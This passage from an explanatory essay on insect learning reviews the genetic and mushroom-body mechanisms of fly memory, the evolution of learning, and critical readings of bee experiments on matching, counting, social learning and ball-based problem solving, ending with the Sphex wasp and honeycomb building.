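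In the earlier maze, *dunce* and *rutabaga* flies scored below 0.05, which suggested that they could hardly learn at all. With Tully and Quinn's stronger training, *dunce*, *rutabaga* and *amnesiac* flies all learned to avoid the odour, but within half an hour they had forgotten much of what they learned. After that they forgot more slowly, and some avoidance lasted at least three hours.

These results make it harder to apply a learning criterion. If Tully and Quinn had kept the old training, they might have concluded that *dunce* flies cannot learn. With the new training, the flies pass if a change in behaviour must last half an hour to count as learning, but they may not if it must last a day. Either way, a change to one gene can greatly reduce a fly's ability to learn while leaving most of its other abilities intact.

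The *dunce* and *rutabaga* mutations have opposite effects on cyclic AMP, a molecule that carries signals inside cells. The normal *dunce* gene provides an enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP, and the normal *rutabaga* gene provides one that makes it. A fly therefore learns poorly both when it has too much cyclic AMP and when it cannot make enough at the right moment.

### What changes in the brain

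Much of this learning takes place in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain, each with a cap and a stalk. Chittka and colleagues describe them as the main site where insects store and retrieve memories. Some of the earliest evidence came from bees. Menzel and colleagues touched parts of the brain with cold needles after a single trial, and chilling the mushroom bodies within five to seven minutes made the bees forget. Chilling the lateral horn, which also receives information about smells, did not.

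Researchers have worked out the mechanism in most detail in flies. For an odour that comes with a shock, it works roughly as follows:

1. The odour activates sensory cells on the antennae. Their signals pass through a first processing centre, the antennal lobe, and on to the mushroom bodies.
2. Each mushroom body has more than 1,900 small neurons called Kenyon cells. A Kenyon cell receives signals from only a handful of input neurons and fires only when several of them are active together. A large neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells keeps their activity down further, so only about 5 to 10 per cent of them fire for any one odour.
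3. The Kenyon cells connect to a much smaller number of output neurons. Some of these promote approach and others promote avoidance. For an unfamiliar odour the two are roughly in balance.
4. The shock activates a group of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. These neurons release it mainly where Kenyon cells connect to the output neurons that promote approach.
5. The dopamine weakens the connections of the Kenyon cells that are active at that moment. The connections of silent Kenyon cells hardly change.
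6. When the fly meets the odour again, the same Kenyon cells fire, but they now drive the approach neurons less. Avoidance wins.

Sugar works in the opposite direction. It activates a different group of dopamine neurons, which weaken the connections to output neurons that promote avoidance.

A simplified example shows why a fly can learn to avoid one odour without avoiding all of them. Suppose that a mushroom body has 2,000 Kenyon cells, and that each odour activates 100 of them. Each active cell adds one unit to approach and one to avoidance, so the total is 100 for each and the fly is indifferent. Training then reduces the approach connections of the 100 active cells to 0.4 units each. The trained odour now gives 40 units of approach against 100 of avoidance, and the fly turns away. A different odour also activates 100 cells, but only about five of them would be the same by chance, so it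 gives about 97 units of approach against 100 of avoidance and the fly remains almost indifferent.

The *rutabaga* enzyme helps explain how a connection can register that two things happened together, because it makes the most cyclic AMP when dopamine reaches a Kenyon cell that has just been active. In later experiments, restoring the working gene only in the mushroom bodies of *rutabaga* flies was enough to bring back their short-term memory for odours.

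Experimenters can also replace the reward or punishment with direct activation of the neurons that signal it. *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences* describes flies trained with an odour paired with artificial activation of certain reward neurons. When hungry, these flies later pursued the odour through electric shocks and in preference to food, but flies trained with sugar did not. In bees, Martin Hammer showed in 1993 that activating a single neuron just after an odour could replace sugar as the reward. That neuron releases octopamine, a chemical messenger related to the dopamine released by the fly neurons.

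Researchers can check this account against maps of the fly's neural wiring. The map of a female fly's brain includes every Kenyon cell, and in 2025 a team released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with more than 160,000 neurons. Because the newer map covers both the brain and the nerve cord, researchers can look for routes from the mushroom bodies to the neurons that move the legs.

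The maps also show connections that run back from the output neurons to the dopamine neurons. *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* uses such feedback to explain how a fly could compare expected and actual reward, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule requires. The maps do not show what a fly has learned, because each comes from one dead animal and records which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strongly those connections were working.

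This process looks as mechanical as the reflexes that Romanes contrasted with learning. Someone who thinks intelligence requires more than mechanically adjusting connections can say that the fly lacks it, but would then need to explain how human learning differs, since that also depends on changes in the connections between neurons.

### How many insects can learn?

Bees and flies are convenient to study, but they could be exceptional among insects. The evidence from other insects is broad, though patchy. Based on the figures in Hollis and Guillette's 2015 review, the 14 orders in which researchers have demonstrated association contain about 97 per cent of known insect species. Most of the untested orders are small, such as the angel insects with 32 species. Researchers have tested only a few species in each order, so this does not mean that 97 per cent of species can learn.

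Antlion larvae can learn a cue that signals the arrival of prey. This is surprising because biologists once expected learning mainly in insects that search for food, whereas an antlion larva digs a pit in sand and waits at the bottom for small insects to fall in. Larvae that learn the cue extract food from their prey faster, grow faster and become adults sooner.

Learning also benefits grasshoppers. Hollis and Guillette describe an experiment in which one group could use colour, taste and position to learn where the better food was, while for a control group these cues varied at random. The learners ended with 15 per cent more fat and 11 per cent more non-fat body mass than the control group, and their last stage of growth was 7 per cent shorter.

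Some insects use what they have learned according to what they need. Certain wasps lay their eggs in other insects, called hosts. Hungry wasps of one such species learned to link one odour with food and another with a host. Once they had eaten, they flew to the odour they had linked with a host. This is still association, but the wasp's response depends on its hunger as well as on the odour.

Measured learning speed varies a good deal between species. In *Odor Learning and Its Experience-Dependent Modulation in the South American Native Bumblebee*, only 51 per cent of the trained bumblebees extended the proboscis to the odour by the tenth trial, compared with about 80 per cent of honeybees after three trials in the 1983 experiment. Bumblebees might learn more slowly, or they might be less willing to extend the proboscis while strapped into a tube, so comparing the two species in one apparatus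 does not show which is the better learner.

### Does learning evolve only where it pays?

Biologists who expect learning to evolve only in some species point to its disadvantages. A young animal makes mistakes while it learns, its parents may have to look after it for longer, and it may need a more complex nervous system. The benefits of learning outweigh these disadvantages only in certain environments.

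The biologist David Stephens distinguished between change from one generation to the next and change within a lifetime. Suppose only one colour of flower has nectar. If that colour is always blue, an inborn preference for blue is enough, and bees don't need to learn. If the colour changes every hour, what a bee learns is out of date by the time the bee uses it. Learning helps when the colour differs from one generation to the next but stays the same through a bee's life.

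In Stephens and Aimee Dunlap's later version of this idea, learning should evolve when an animal's experience is a more reliable guide than a fixed response. If a fixed preference leads to good food 70 per cent of the time, selection favours learning when a learned cue does so 85 per cent of the time, and the fixed preference when the cue does so only 60 per cent of the time. Stephens and Dunlap tested this by breeding fruit flies for many generations under different conditions, and found that learning increased or declined as their model predicted.

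Neuroscientists who expect every animal with a nervous system to learn base this on how neurons work. Neurons change their connections as they are used, and some of the genes that shape circuits in a growing brain are also active in adult learning. On this view, an animal needs little more to learn than a sense organ and a simple circuit whose connections can grow stronger. Hollis and Guillette support this view, noting that traits biologists once used to predict which insects can learn, such as a long life or active search for food, have failed as predictors, and that better-controlled new experiments have usually confirmed disputed cases of learning.

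This does not quite settle the matter, because researchers have not tested most species and may never publish their failures to train an insect. The list of successes would therefore grow under either view. Failures are also hard to interpret, as the *dunce* flies showed.

Hollis and Guillette try to reconcile the two views by suggesting that association is the default and that selection can override it where fixed behaviour works better. Dunlap and Stephens's results with flies would then show when animals lose flexibility, not when they first acquire it. There are hints that animals can switch learning off. Starving fruit flies stop forming an energy-intensive kind of long-term memory, and desert locusts stop learning certain aversions when they are crowded. Hollis and Guillette think that the disadvantages of learning that biologists have measured come mainly from abilities more complex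 than simple association.

If any nervous system can form associations, nearly every animal meets the learning criterion for intelligence, and the criterion cannot distinguish a bee from a flea. If learning evolves only where it is useful, the criterion distinguishes some insects from others, but according to how predictable their surroundings have been. A species could fail because its inborn responses already worked well.

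### Queens and workers

Bumblebee queens and workers can be used to compare learning within a single species. Nearly all earlier research used workers, which forage for an established colony. A queen founds a colony alone in spring and has to find food, build a nest and keep her first larvae warm. Felicity Muth netted queens in the Sierra Nevada and found that they learned to connect colours with sugar faster than workers did, according to a University of California article by Douglas Fox. Her results, published in 2021, did not rule out that queens simply see better.

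Kimball and Muth (2026) repeated the comparison with scents in *Bumblebee queens are better at olfactory learning and more sensitive to scents than workers*. They caught 48 queens and 44 workers of a wild species, *Bombus vosnesenskii*, and taught them which of two flower scents came with sugar. After five training trials, they gave each bee six tests without sugar, and the queens made fewer errors.

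Kimball and Muth tested whether the queens had done better because their larger size gave them a keener sense of smell. They gave all the bees four more training trials and then tested them with scents diluted up to a million times. Queens and workers now performed equally well, which suggests that the queens' earlier advantage had another cause. In a laboratory experiment on another species, *Bombus impatiens*, however, queens did detect weaker scents than workers. The training scents in the field were much stronger than those in the dilution tests, so differences in sensitivity probably mattered little.

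Queens and workers are both daughters of a queen, and differences in development determine which they become. Faster learning in queens therefore fits the idea that learning is better where more depends on it, but the difference is in how fast the bees learn, not whether they can. The finding also shows that learning and performance can differ in ordinary animals. Anyone who tested the bees only after the extra training would rate queens and workers as equally skilled, although the queens had needed less experience.

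## Rules, numbers and new solutions in bees

A bee that flies to blue because blue was paired with sugar needs only an association. Researchers have also reported that bees match objects, count, reason by elimination and use a ball as a step. A person would need more than association for these tasks, but a bee may solve them in a simpler way. If intelligence required learning relational rules, whether bees qualified would depend on which results held up after researchers had checked for simpler explanations.

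### Matching a sample

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to fly past a sample, such as a blue disc, into a Y-shaped maze whose two arms were marked blue and yellow. The sugar was always in the arm that matched the sample. Because the sample changed between visits, each colour led to sugar about half the time. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule both colours would end up equally attractive, so a bee that learned only about colours would do no better than chance.

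The bees learned to match colours. When the researchers replaced the colours with striped patterns the bees had not seen in training, the bees still chose the matching pattern about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Bees trained with smells could also match colours. Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose whatever did not match.

The sceptical explanation is that matching takes a lot of training, during which an animal may learn something simpler. Martin-Ordas (2025), in *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees*, notes that an animal can respond to how varied the objects in front of it look without identifying any relation between them.

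A computer model that Alex Cope and colleagues published in 2018 suggests another way bees could match stimuli without a concept of sameness. It is based on the mushroom bodies, where bees and flies store associations. The model's Kenyon cells respond less strongly to a stimulus they have just responded to. Suppose a new stimulus produces 100 units of activity and one seen a few seconds ago produces 60. After a blue sample, blue gives 60 and yellow gives 100, so a bee only has to learn that low activity goes with sugar. After a striped sample, the same stripes would also give 60 and a different pattern 100, so what the bee learned about colours works for stripes as well. To learn to choose the stimulus that differs from the sample, it would associate sugar with high activity.

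If bees do match in this way, they still apply the rule "choose the one that matches" to things they have never seen. The model describes how simple parts could produce this ability. It is not evidence that bees lack the ability, but it does weaken the inference from matching to abstract thought.

The result also depends on the materials. In *Prior associations affect bumblebees’ generalization performance in a tool-selection task*, Chow, Lehtonen and colleagues (2022) taught 28 bumblebees to roll a ball to the centre of a platform for sugar. Two balls of different colours lay on the platform, and only the ball that matched the platform's colour earned a reward. After choosing correctly five times in a row, each bee faced a platform in a new colour, with one ball in that colour and two in the familiar colours. A random choice would be right a third of the time.

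| Training colours | New colour | Training bouts before the five correct ones | Bees that chose the matching ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and yellow | Orange-red | 2 | 3 of 7 |
| Blue and orange-red | Yellow | 6 | 6 of 7 |
| Yellow and orange-red | Blue | 6 | 0 of 14 |

Chow and colleagues would have had strong evidence that bumblebees learn the rule if they had used only the second pair of colours, but would have concluded that bumblebees cannot learn it if they had used only the third. Chance is unlikely to explain the 14 failures, because 14 guessing bees would all choose wrongly only about once in 300 times. These bees kept rolling balls in the colours that had earned them sugar.

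Even the six successes may have a simpler explanation. In the test, the matching ball was also the only new one, so a bee drawn to yellow, or to a new ball, would have passed without comparing the ball with the platform. Chow and colleagues suggest that yellow was easy to approach because it resembles orange-red more than blue does.

### Above and below

In 2011 Aurore Avarguès-Weber and colleagues reported that honeybees can learn the relations "above" and "below". Each arm of a maze showed a black cross and one other shape. Some bees found sugar where the shape was above the cross, and others where it was below. After 50 trials the bees chose correctly even when the shape was new to them, apparently because they had learned a relation that holds for any shape.

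The experiment did not show how the bees did it. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, repeated it with cameras recording 120 frames a second and watched 46 hours of film at an eighth of normal speed. In a pilot study, the film showed bees brushing the feeders with their antennae as they flew past, too briefly for a person to notice, which would have told them where the sugar was. So the researchers used new feeders that forced a bee to land and put its head into a tube before it could find out.

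Only 11 of 19 bees learned the task, although all the bees in the original study had. A bee counted as a learner if it chose correctly in at least 60 per cent of the last 20 trials and at least 70 per cent of one of the two blocks of ten. This standard is lenient, because about one in five bees guessing at random would meet it, or about four out of 19. Still, the learners did better than chance with the new shape, choosing correctly 63.6 per cent of the time on the first attempt, compared with 43.8 per cent for the non-learners.

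The film showed what the bees were looking at. A bee usually entered one arm of the maze without regard to the patterns, and 13 of the 19 strongly favoured one side. In about two thirds of cases the first thing it inspected was the lower item, and it then usually went to a feeder without looking at the upper one. This is enough to solve the problem:

- A bee that had learned "above" needed to find the cross at the bottom. If the cross was there, it could feed. If not, it was in the wrong arm.
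- A bee that had learned "below" needed to find anything except the cross at the bottom.

Neither bee has to know where the two items are relative to each other, or learn anything about the other shape. A new shape makes no difference, so success with new shapes is not evidence of a spatial concept.

Towards the end of its training, one bee chose the correct arm in nine of ten trials from the central chamber, before it could inspect either pattern closely. Guiraud and colleagues think it could have switched to a strategy that does involve the relation. They also point out that nobody has checked whether pigeons, monkeys or people who get no verbal instructions use the same shortcut as the bees.

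### Position and elimination

Bumblebees can do some relational tasks without training. Martin-Ordas caught 30 wild bumblebees in plastic tubes and showed each a row of three identical blue paper strips, only one of which had sugar on it. She then replaced the strips with a second row. If the sugar had been on the left strip, the corresponding choice was the left strip in the new row. The new strips carried only water, so the bees could not identify the corresponding strip by taste.

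The bees chose the corresponding strip more often than the one time in three expected by chance, whether the second row was below the first or beside it. They did worst when the sugar had been in the middle. An animal has to locate the middle strip relative to the two others, whereas an end strip is next to an edge. Great apes also find the middle harder in a similar task with cups.

The bees might instead have gone to whichever new strip was closest to where they had found sugar. Martin-Ordas tested this on another 30 bees by shifting one row sideways, so that for two of the three positions the closest strip was the wrong one. Overall, the bees still chose correctly more often than expected by chance. They did best at the position where the closest strip was also the correct one, so nearness probably helped them but did not fully explain their success.

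If food is in one of two places and one is empty, a person can infer that it is in the other. An earlier study, *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* (Martin-Ordas, 2024), tested bees for this kind of inference. Bees touched one strip, found no sugar on it, and then chose between that strip and another. They chose the other strip more often than chance, including on the first trial. But they would also do this if they were simply avoiding the strip where they had found no sugar.

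Martin-Ordas therefore gave new bees three strips. In familiarisation trials the sugar was always on one of a particular pair, such as the left and middle strips. When a bee then found one of the pair empty, two untried strips remained. A bee that was only avoiding the empty strip should have chosen between them at random, but the bees preferred the other strip of the pair. When the middle strip was empty, they chose the correct outer strip in 64 per cent of trials and the wrong outer strip in 23 per cent.

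Association could also produce this result. In training, the bees had found sugar at both places in the pair and never at the third. A bee would therefore choose correctly if it avoided the strip it had just tried and then went where it had found sugar before.

A third experiment with two pairs of strips avoids that problem, because each pair had held sugar. After touching an empty strip in one pair, the bees chose its partner in 64.7 per cent of trials. However, the partner was also the nearest alternative, since the strips within a pair were 4 millimetres apart and the pairs were 15 millimetres apart. Martin-Ordas tried to keep distance from influencing the choice by inserting the strips only when the bee was not close to them. She also considers whether finding one strip empty draws the bee's attention to that pair, and argues against this from the three-strip results. She describes the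 bees' performance as "consistent with inferential reasoning", which is fair, since simpler explanations are consistent with much of it too.

### Counting, zero and arithmetic

Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* lists a sense of rhythm, simple mathematics and an understanding of zero among the abilities researchers have credited to bees. The claims about numbers have drawn the most detailed criticism.

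In 2008 Marie Dacke and Mandyam Srinivasan trained honeybees to find food in a tunnel after passing a certain number of landmarks. For numbers up to four, the bees still searched near the right landmark when the researchers removed the food and changed the distance between landmarks, so distance alone could not have guided them.

In a 2018 study, Scarlett Howard and colleagues taught bees to choose whichever of two cards had fewer shapes. When the bees were first offered a blank card, they tended to treat it as fewer than one. The next year the same group reported that bees could add and subtract. Each bee saw a card with some shapes at the entrance to a maze. If the shapes were blue, the sugar was with the card that had one more shape, and if they were yellow, it was with the card that had one fewer. After 100 training trials, 14 bees chose correctly in 63 to 72 per cent of test choices.

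A bee could get some of these answers right by learning that blue means "more" and yellow means "less", without adding exactly one. That rule would still require a comparison, but not arithmetic.

A more basic difficulty is that cards with different numbers of shapes nearly always differ in other ways. A card with one square whose sides are 4 centimetres long has 16 square centimetres of black and 16 centimetres of edge. Four squares with 2-centimetre sides have the same area as the single square but 32 centimetres of edge. Four squares with 1-centimetre sides have the same length of edge as the single square but an area of only 4 square centimetres. An experimenter who uses squares can equalise area or edge length but not both, and a bee can learn to use the one that still differs instead of number.

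In 2021, HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues trained bees on cards of the sort commonly used to study number. The bees did well, but further tests showed that they had learned continuous features of the patterns rather than the number of items. A network model that combined simple visual filters with an associative rule could learn the same task. It also reproduced behaviour that other researchers had taken as evidence of a sense of number, although nothing in it processed numbers. On this account, a bee that has learned to prefer less pattern will choose a blank card because it has the least pattern of all.

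This criticism applies more to the cards than to Dacke and Srinivasan's tunnel, where the bees passed the landmarks one at a time and the spacing varied. Bees may therefore be able to count a few things in sequence even if they judge cards another way.

Counting items one at a time also takes very few neurons. In 2019 Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka built a network of four model neurons that could estimate the number of items in a display. It could do this because its input matched what a bee sees as it flies along a card and inspects the items one by one. Each item produces a change from light to dark, and the network adds a small amount to a stored total at each change. Because the bee moves from item to item, it doesn't need to process the whole scene at once, as a larger brain might.

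### Strings, balls and boxes

Other experiments have given bees objects to handle, often with another bee to watch. In 2016 Sylvain Alem, Chittka and colleagues put artificial flowers under a transparent sheet, so that a bumblebee could see a flower but had to pull a string to get it out. The researchers trained 40 bees in small steps, and 23 learned to do it. Only two of 110 untrained bees solved the task on their own, but about 60 per cent of the 25 bees that had watched a trained bee learned to pull the string.

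The researchers attributed this to associative learning. A bee that watches another pull a string is drawn to the string and to the spot where the other bee pulled, then learns by trial and error what to do there. It also sees each pull bring the flower closer, which can guide it even if it does not understand how strings work.

The same laboratory then gave bumblebees a task less like foraging, in which they had to move a ball into a hole in the middle of a platform to get sugar water. According to Live Science's *Goal! Ball-Rolling Bees Score Big Science Wins*, the researchers used a plastic bee on a transparent rod to show some bees what to do, and these bees later served as demonstrators. The team then compared three groups. One watched a trained bee, one watched a ball apparently move by itself, and one saw no movement but found the ball already in the middle with the sugar. The bees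 that had watched another bee did best.

Each observer had watched three demonstrations in which a bee moved the farthest of three balls. The demonstrators did this because the researchers had fixed the closer balls in place during their training. On their own, the observers moved the closest ball instead. They also used a ball of a different colour, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning*.

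So the observers had learned something general, that a ball in the middle brings sugar, rather than copying the demonstrator's movements. They got the same result with less effort, but they did not need to compare the two methods to do this, because a bee that has learned to move balls will probably start with the first one it reaches, which is usually the closest.

Experiments with a puzzle box show that bees can learn from each other a behaviour they apparently cannot learn alone. The box in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle box solutions via social learning* opened in one step, and several bees in colonies without a demonstrator taught themselves to open it. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) later added a step, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which gave no reward by itself, before it could push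 a red tab that turned the lid and uncovered the sugar.

Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box. One bee pushed a blue tab all the way but never did it again. Even training a demonstrator was difficult. Bees readily learned to push the red tab but would not touch the blue one until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. The training took about two days, compared with several hours for the simpler box.

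Bridges and colleagues then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators, for up to 13.3 hours in total. Five learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for the blue tab. Two of the five later opened ten or more boxes by themselves.

The demonstrators used two techniques. Some pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red one. Others squeezed between the tabs in a single movement. All five bees that learned to open the box had watched demonstrators that squeezed, and none of the five bees that watched the other technique succeeded. There was no sign that demonstrators that squeezed opened more boxes. Squeezing may have helped observers learn because it shortens the time between the unrewarded step and the sugar, and a short gap makes an association easier to learn. If so, the demonstrators made the problem easier for observers rather than giving them a plan to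 copy.

The result still matters for judging bees by how they learn, because the same animals succeeded or failed depending on whether they had company. Testing bees alone would have underestimated them. However, the title's claim that the behaviour is "too complex to innovate alone" rests on three colonies that never managed it, and a failure to learn is weaker evidence than a success.

### A ball as a ladder

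In June 2026 *Science* published the strongest claim so far, that bumblebees can solve a new problem without training on the solution or another bee to watch. Akshaye Bhambore led the work at the University of Oulu in Finland, with Olli Loukola, who had also worked on the string and ball experiments. They based their experiment on one by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who over a century ago hung a banana out of reach of chimpanzees and watched them stack boxes to get it.

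What the bees already knew is the key to interpreting the result. Prisco, in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, gives the steps:

1. A bee explored a small round arena with a blue artificial flower on the floor. The flower contained sugar solution. A light foam ball lay nearby, so that the bee could get used to it.
2. The researchers put the ball on top of the flower. The bee had to push it away to drink.
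3. In the test, the flower was on the ceiling, above one of four pits in the floor. The ball was somewhere else in the arena.

The arena was about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high, so a bee could not fly in it or reach the ceiling while standing. To get to the flower, a bee had to roll the ball into the correct pit and climb onto it. Each bee had one attempt of up to 15 minutes (Bhambore, Akmeşe and colleagues, 2026, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees*).

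About three quarters of the bees solved it. Loukola had expected 15 to 20 per cent, according to Courthouse News' *Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving*.

Two other groups took the same test, one that had encountered the flower but not the ball and one that had encountered neither. Prisco writes that these bees could not solve the puzzle, while Courthouse News reports only that they were less likely to. Loukola says this is because bees have to lose their fear of the ball and learn that blue means food. That limits what the comparison shows, since a bee that is afraid of the ball or has no interest in blue will fail whether or not it could have worked out the solution.

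Chance is a more serious worry, because bumblebees like rolling balls and will do it without any reward. Suppose that a bee drops the ball into one of the four pits at random, takes it out and tries again. The probability that it has hit the correct pit at least once after n tries is:

1 − (3/4)ⁿ

A bee choosing at random would have a 25 per cent chance of success after one try and a 76 per cent chance after five, so a success rate of three quarters in 15 minutes would prove little by itself. The better evidence is that most of the successful bees took the ball to the correct spot without first trying the wrong ones, as Courthouse News reports.

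### When the flower is out of sight

A bee might also succeed by steering the ball towards a flower it can see, correcting course as it goes. The researchers ran further tests to prevent this, and Bhambore and colleagues describe those tests in their data record.

In the first experiment, a barrier hid the flower from the ball's starting point. A harder version had three barriers, and the bee had to move the ball through several compartments. Some bees got this version without a flower, to show how often a ball would reach the last compartment if the bee had nothing to aim for. In the final experiment, the arena had two compartments, with a flower in only one. The bees had seen where the flower was but could not see it from the ball, and they had to take the ball to the correct side.

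News reports most often quote the result that 16 of 22 bees, or 73 per cent, succeeded. Smithsonian magazine says that this was the test with a wall, in which a bee had to find the flower, bring the ball through a small opening and put it in the pit underneath, which fits the single-barrier test. *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* (Kovac, 2026) gives the same figure as though it covered the whole study, which had several groups of bees. Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps and elephants* (2026) reports a success rate of about 80 per cent with barriers.

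Although the flower was hidden, the bees could walk round and look for it during the test. The researchers recorded how often each bee inspected each compartment and which one it checked last before it moved the ball. Chittka, who did not take part in the study, compares the task to finding a broken light bulb, going to another room for a ladder and coming back to the right place. James Nieh, a biologist who was also not involved, concludes that bees can remember a hidden goal and move an object in relation to it. The evidence supports this conservative reading well, because an animal that responded only to what was in front of it could not do this.

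A few bees that failed the test had found another way to get the sugar. They hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower directly, without using the ball. Bhambore told Kovac that the researchers did not count these bees as successes and left them out of the published paper.

### Insight or recombination?

Prisco describes insight as grasping why an action works without trial and error, imitation or previous knowledge. The bees meet part of this description, since they had no demonstrator and could not learn the solution through reward during the test. Each bee was tested once and got sugar only at the end. But they did rely on previous knowledge, because bees without it did worse. If no previous knowledge were allowed, Köhler's chimpanzees would also fail, since they had boxes and sticks to explore.

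An older experiment shows that pigeons can solve a new problem by combining skills they have already learned. In 1984 the psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor, and separately to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana. When the pigeons then found the banana out of reach and the box elsewhere, they pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it. Pigeons that had learned only one of the two skills did not solve the problem.

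Bhambore's bees had learned less than those pigeons. Nobody had taught them to climb on the ball or take it to a target, and in the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore emphasises that they had never been trained to roll it. They had, however, pushed a ball off a flower to get sugar, so they had learned that moving a ball could bring a reward when something blue was nearby. In the test they had to do the opposite and bring the ball to the flower.

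Here is how a bee might get there without understanding what the ball is for:

1. It remembers where the blue flower is and is drawn back to that place.
2. It is inclined to handle the ball, because it enjoys doing so and because moving a ball has led to sugar.
3. A bee moves a ball by gripping it and walking backwards, as Chow and colleagues observed in their experiment, so the ball goes where the bee goes.
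4. If the bee returns to the flower with the ball, the ball falls into the pit below.
5. The bee climbs over the ball while it is searching, and finds that it can reach the flower.

The bee could take these steps without foreseeing that the ball will let it reach higher. The hidden-flower tests don't rule this explanation out, because a bee that can't see the flower may still remember it. A comparison with bees that had no flower doesn't rule it out either, since those bees would have nothing to draw them back.

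Bridges's puzzle boxes give some support to this account. Bees did not push a blue tab that brought no immediate reward, even in colonies that had weeks to try. Moving a ball across an arena brings no immediate reward either, yet most bees did it within 15 minutes. If bees could generally work out that an unrewarded step leads to food, they would probably have pushed the tab too. The difference makes sense if rolling a ball is attractive in itself and pushing a tab is not.

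However, the steps above need several things to go right in order, and it is not obvious why a bee heading for a remembered flower would take a ball with it. If this happened by coincidence, one would expect many detours, but the reports describe most of the successful bees taking direct routes, as a bee that intended to use the ball would. Loukola believes the bees had this goal and needed to "kind of understand the physics of the task", though he does not claim that they think as people do.

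"Recombination of learned associations" is the safer description for now, but it still means that an animal combines separate things it has learned into a new sequence and gets it right the first time. That does not fit neatly into the Standard View that Halina describes, which separates trial and error from working out the answer beforehand.

The two explanations predict different behaviour if the object changes. Bhambore told Smithsonian magazine's source that the team wants to find out whether bees can tell a useful object from a useless one. A bee that is only drawn to balls and to blue should bring a ball too small to stand on as readily as one of the right size, while a bee that understands why the ball helps should leave the small one.

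## Skill without learning

The experiments on bees bear on the claim that whatever can learn is intelligent. The learning criterion also claims that nothing is intelligent unless it can learn. A counterexample to this second claim would be something clearly intelligent that cannot learn. The most likely candidates are insects acting on instinct, people with damaged memories and computer programs that have finished training.

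### The digger wasp

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to a burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and pulls the cricket in. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside, she fetched it back to the entrance and went in again without it. He did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

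The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the wasp's behaviour to computer subroutines. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story in his books for decades. They took it to show that a fixed sequence of steps can look like thought. Chollet's formula treats instinct similarly, giving a score of zero to skill that is entirely built in.

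In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to the original reports and found that they did not support such a simple account. Fabre had also tested a second colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few repeats. Wooldridge probably took the forty repeats from a 1931 popular science book, but he left out an American wasp, described in the same paragraph, that broke the routine.

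George and Elizabeth Peckham, Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann all repeated the test, some of them with wasps that hunt caterpillars or grasshoppers. Keijzer gives their results:

| Observer | Wasp | What happened when the observer kept moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times; wasps in another colony stopped after a few |
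| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp stopped after 4, 4 and 7 repeats on different days |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Wasps stopped after up to 20 repeats |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Wasps stopped after 3 or 4 repeats at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 stopped earlier, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 did not finish |

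The repeated visit is probably useful too. Some of Teschner's wasps used it to turn round, because they could only pull the caterpillar in after coming out head first. Brockmann thought that prey easily gets stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards.

A wasp can break the routine without learning. The Peckhams' wasp took four repeats to break it on the first day and seven on the last, so she had apparently not remembered what had worked before. When Brockmann retested 14 wasps, 5 broke the routine, about the same proportion as the first time. An inborn rule such as "after several failures, pull the prey straight in" would explain both results.

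Yet these wasps do learn. A female *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once, and visits each without prey before she brings more caterpillars. Baerends replaced the natural nests with plaster ones so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. What a wasp found on her inspection determined how many she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. The species can therefore remember the state of several nests, although it also repeated a pointless-looking visit up to twenty times.

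### Building comb

Darwin called the building of honeycomb "the most wonderful of all known instincts". Gallo and Chittka argue in *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?* (2018) that bees learn part of it. Their main evidence comes from *Untersuchungen zum Bauverhalten der Honigbiene (Apis mellifica)* (1979), in which von Oelsen and Rademacher raised young bees in plastic comb with round cells, so that the bees had never encountered a hexagon. The 600 to 800 bees still built 441 six-sided cells, but these varied a good deal in shape and size, and some other cells had four, five or seven sides. The hexagon seems to be inborn and the neatness at least partly learned, though the experiment used only one colony.

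Most natural cells have a corner at the top, but in some combs the cells are turned so that a flat side is at the top. Von Oelsen and Rademacher found that bees from ordinary comb built 79 per cent of their cells within 15 degrees of the usual position, while bees from turned comb built only 39 per cent that way. They concluded that bees learn the pattern they grew up in. *Cell orientation characteristics of the natural combs of honey bee colonies* disputes this because bees from either kind of comb can build in several orientations. It suggests that the cells already present matter more.

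Another of the 1979 experiments fits that suggestion. The researchers freed young bees from their cells with tweezers, before the bees could walk on any comb, and gave them wax sheets stamped with an unusual pattern. The bees followed the pattern, but when they later got blank strips of wax, they built in the ordinary way, so they had copied what was in front of them without learning it.

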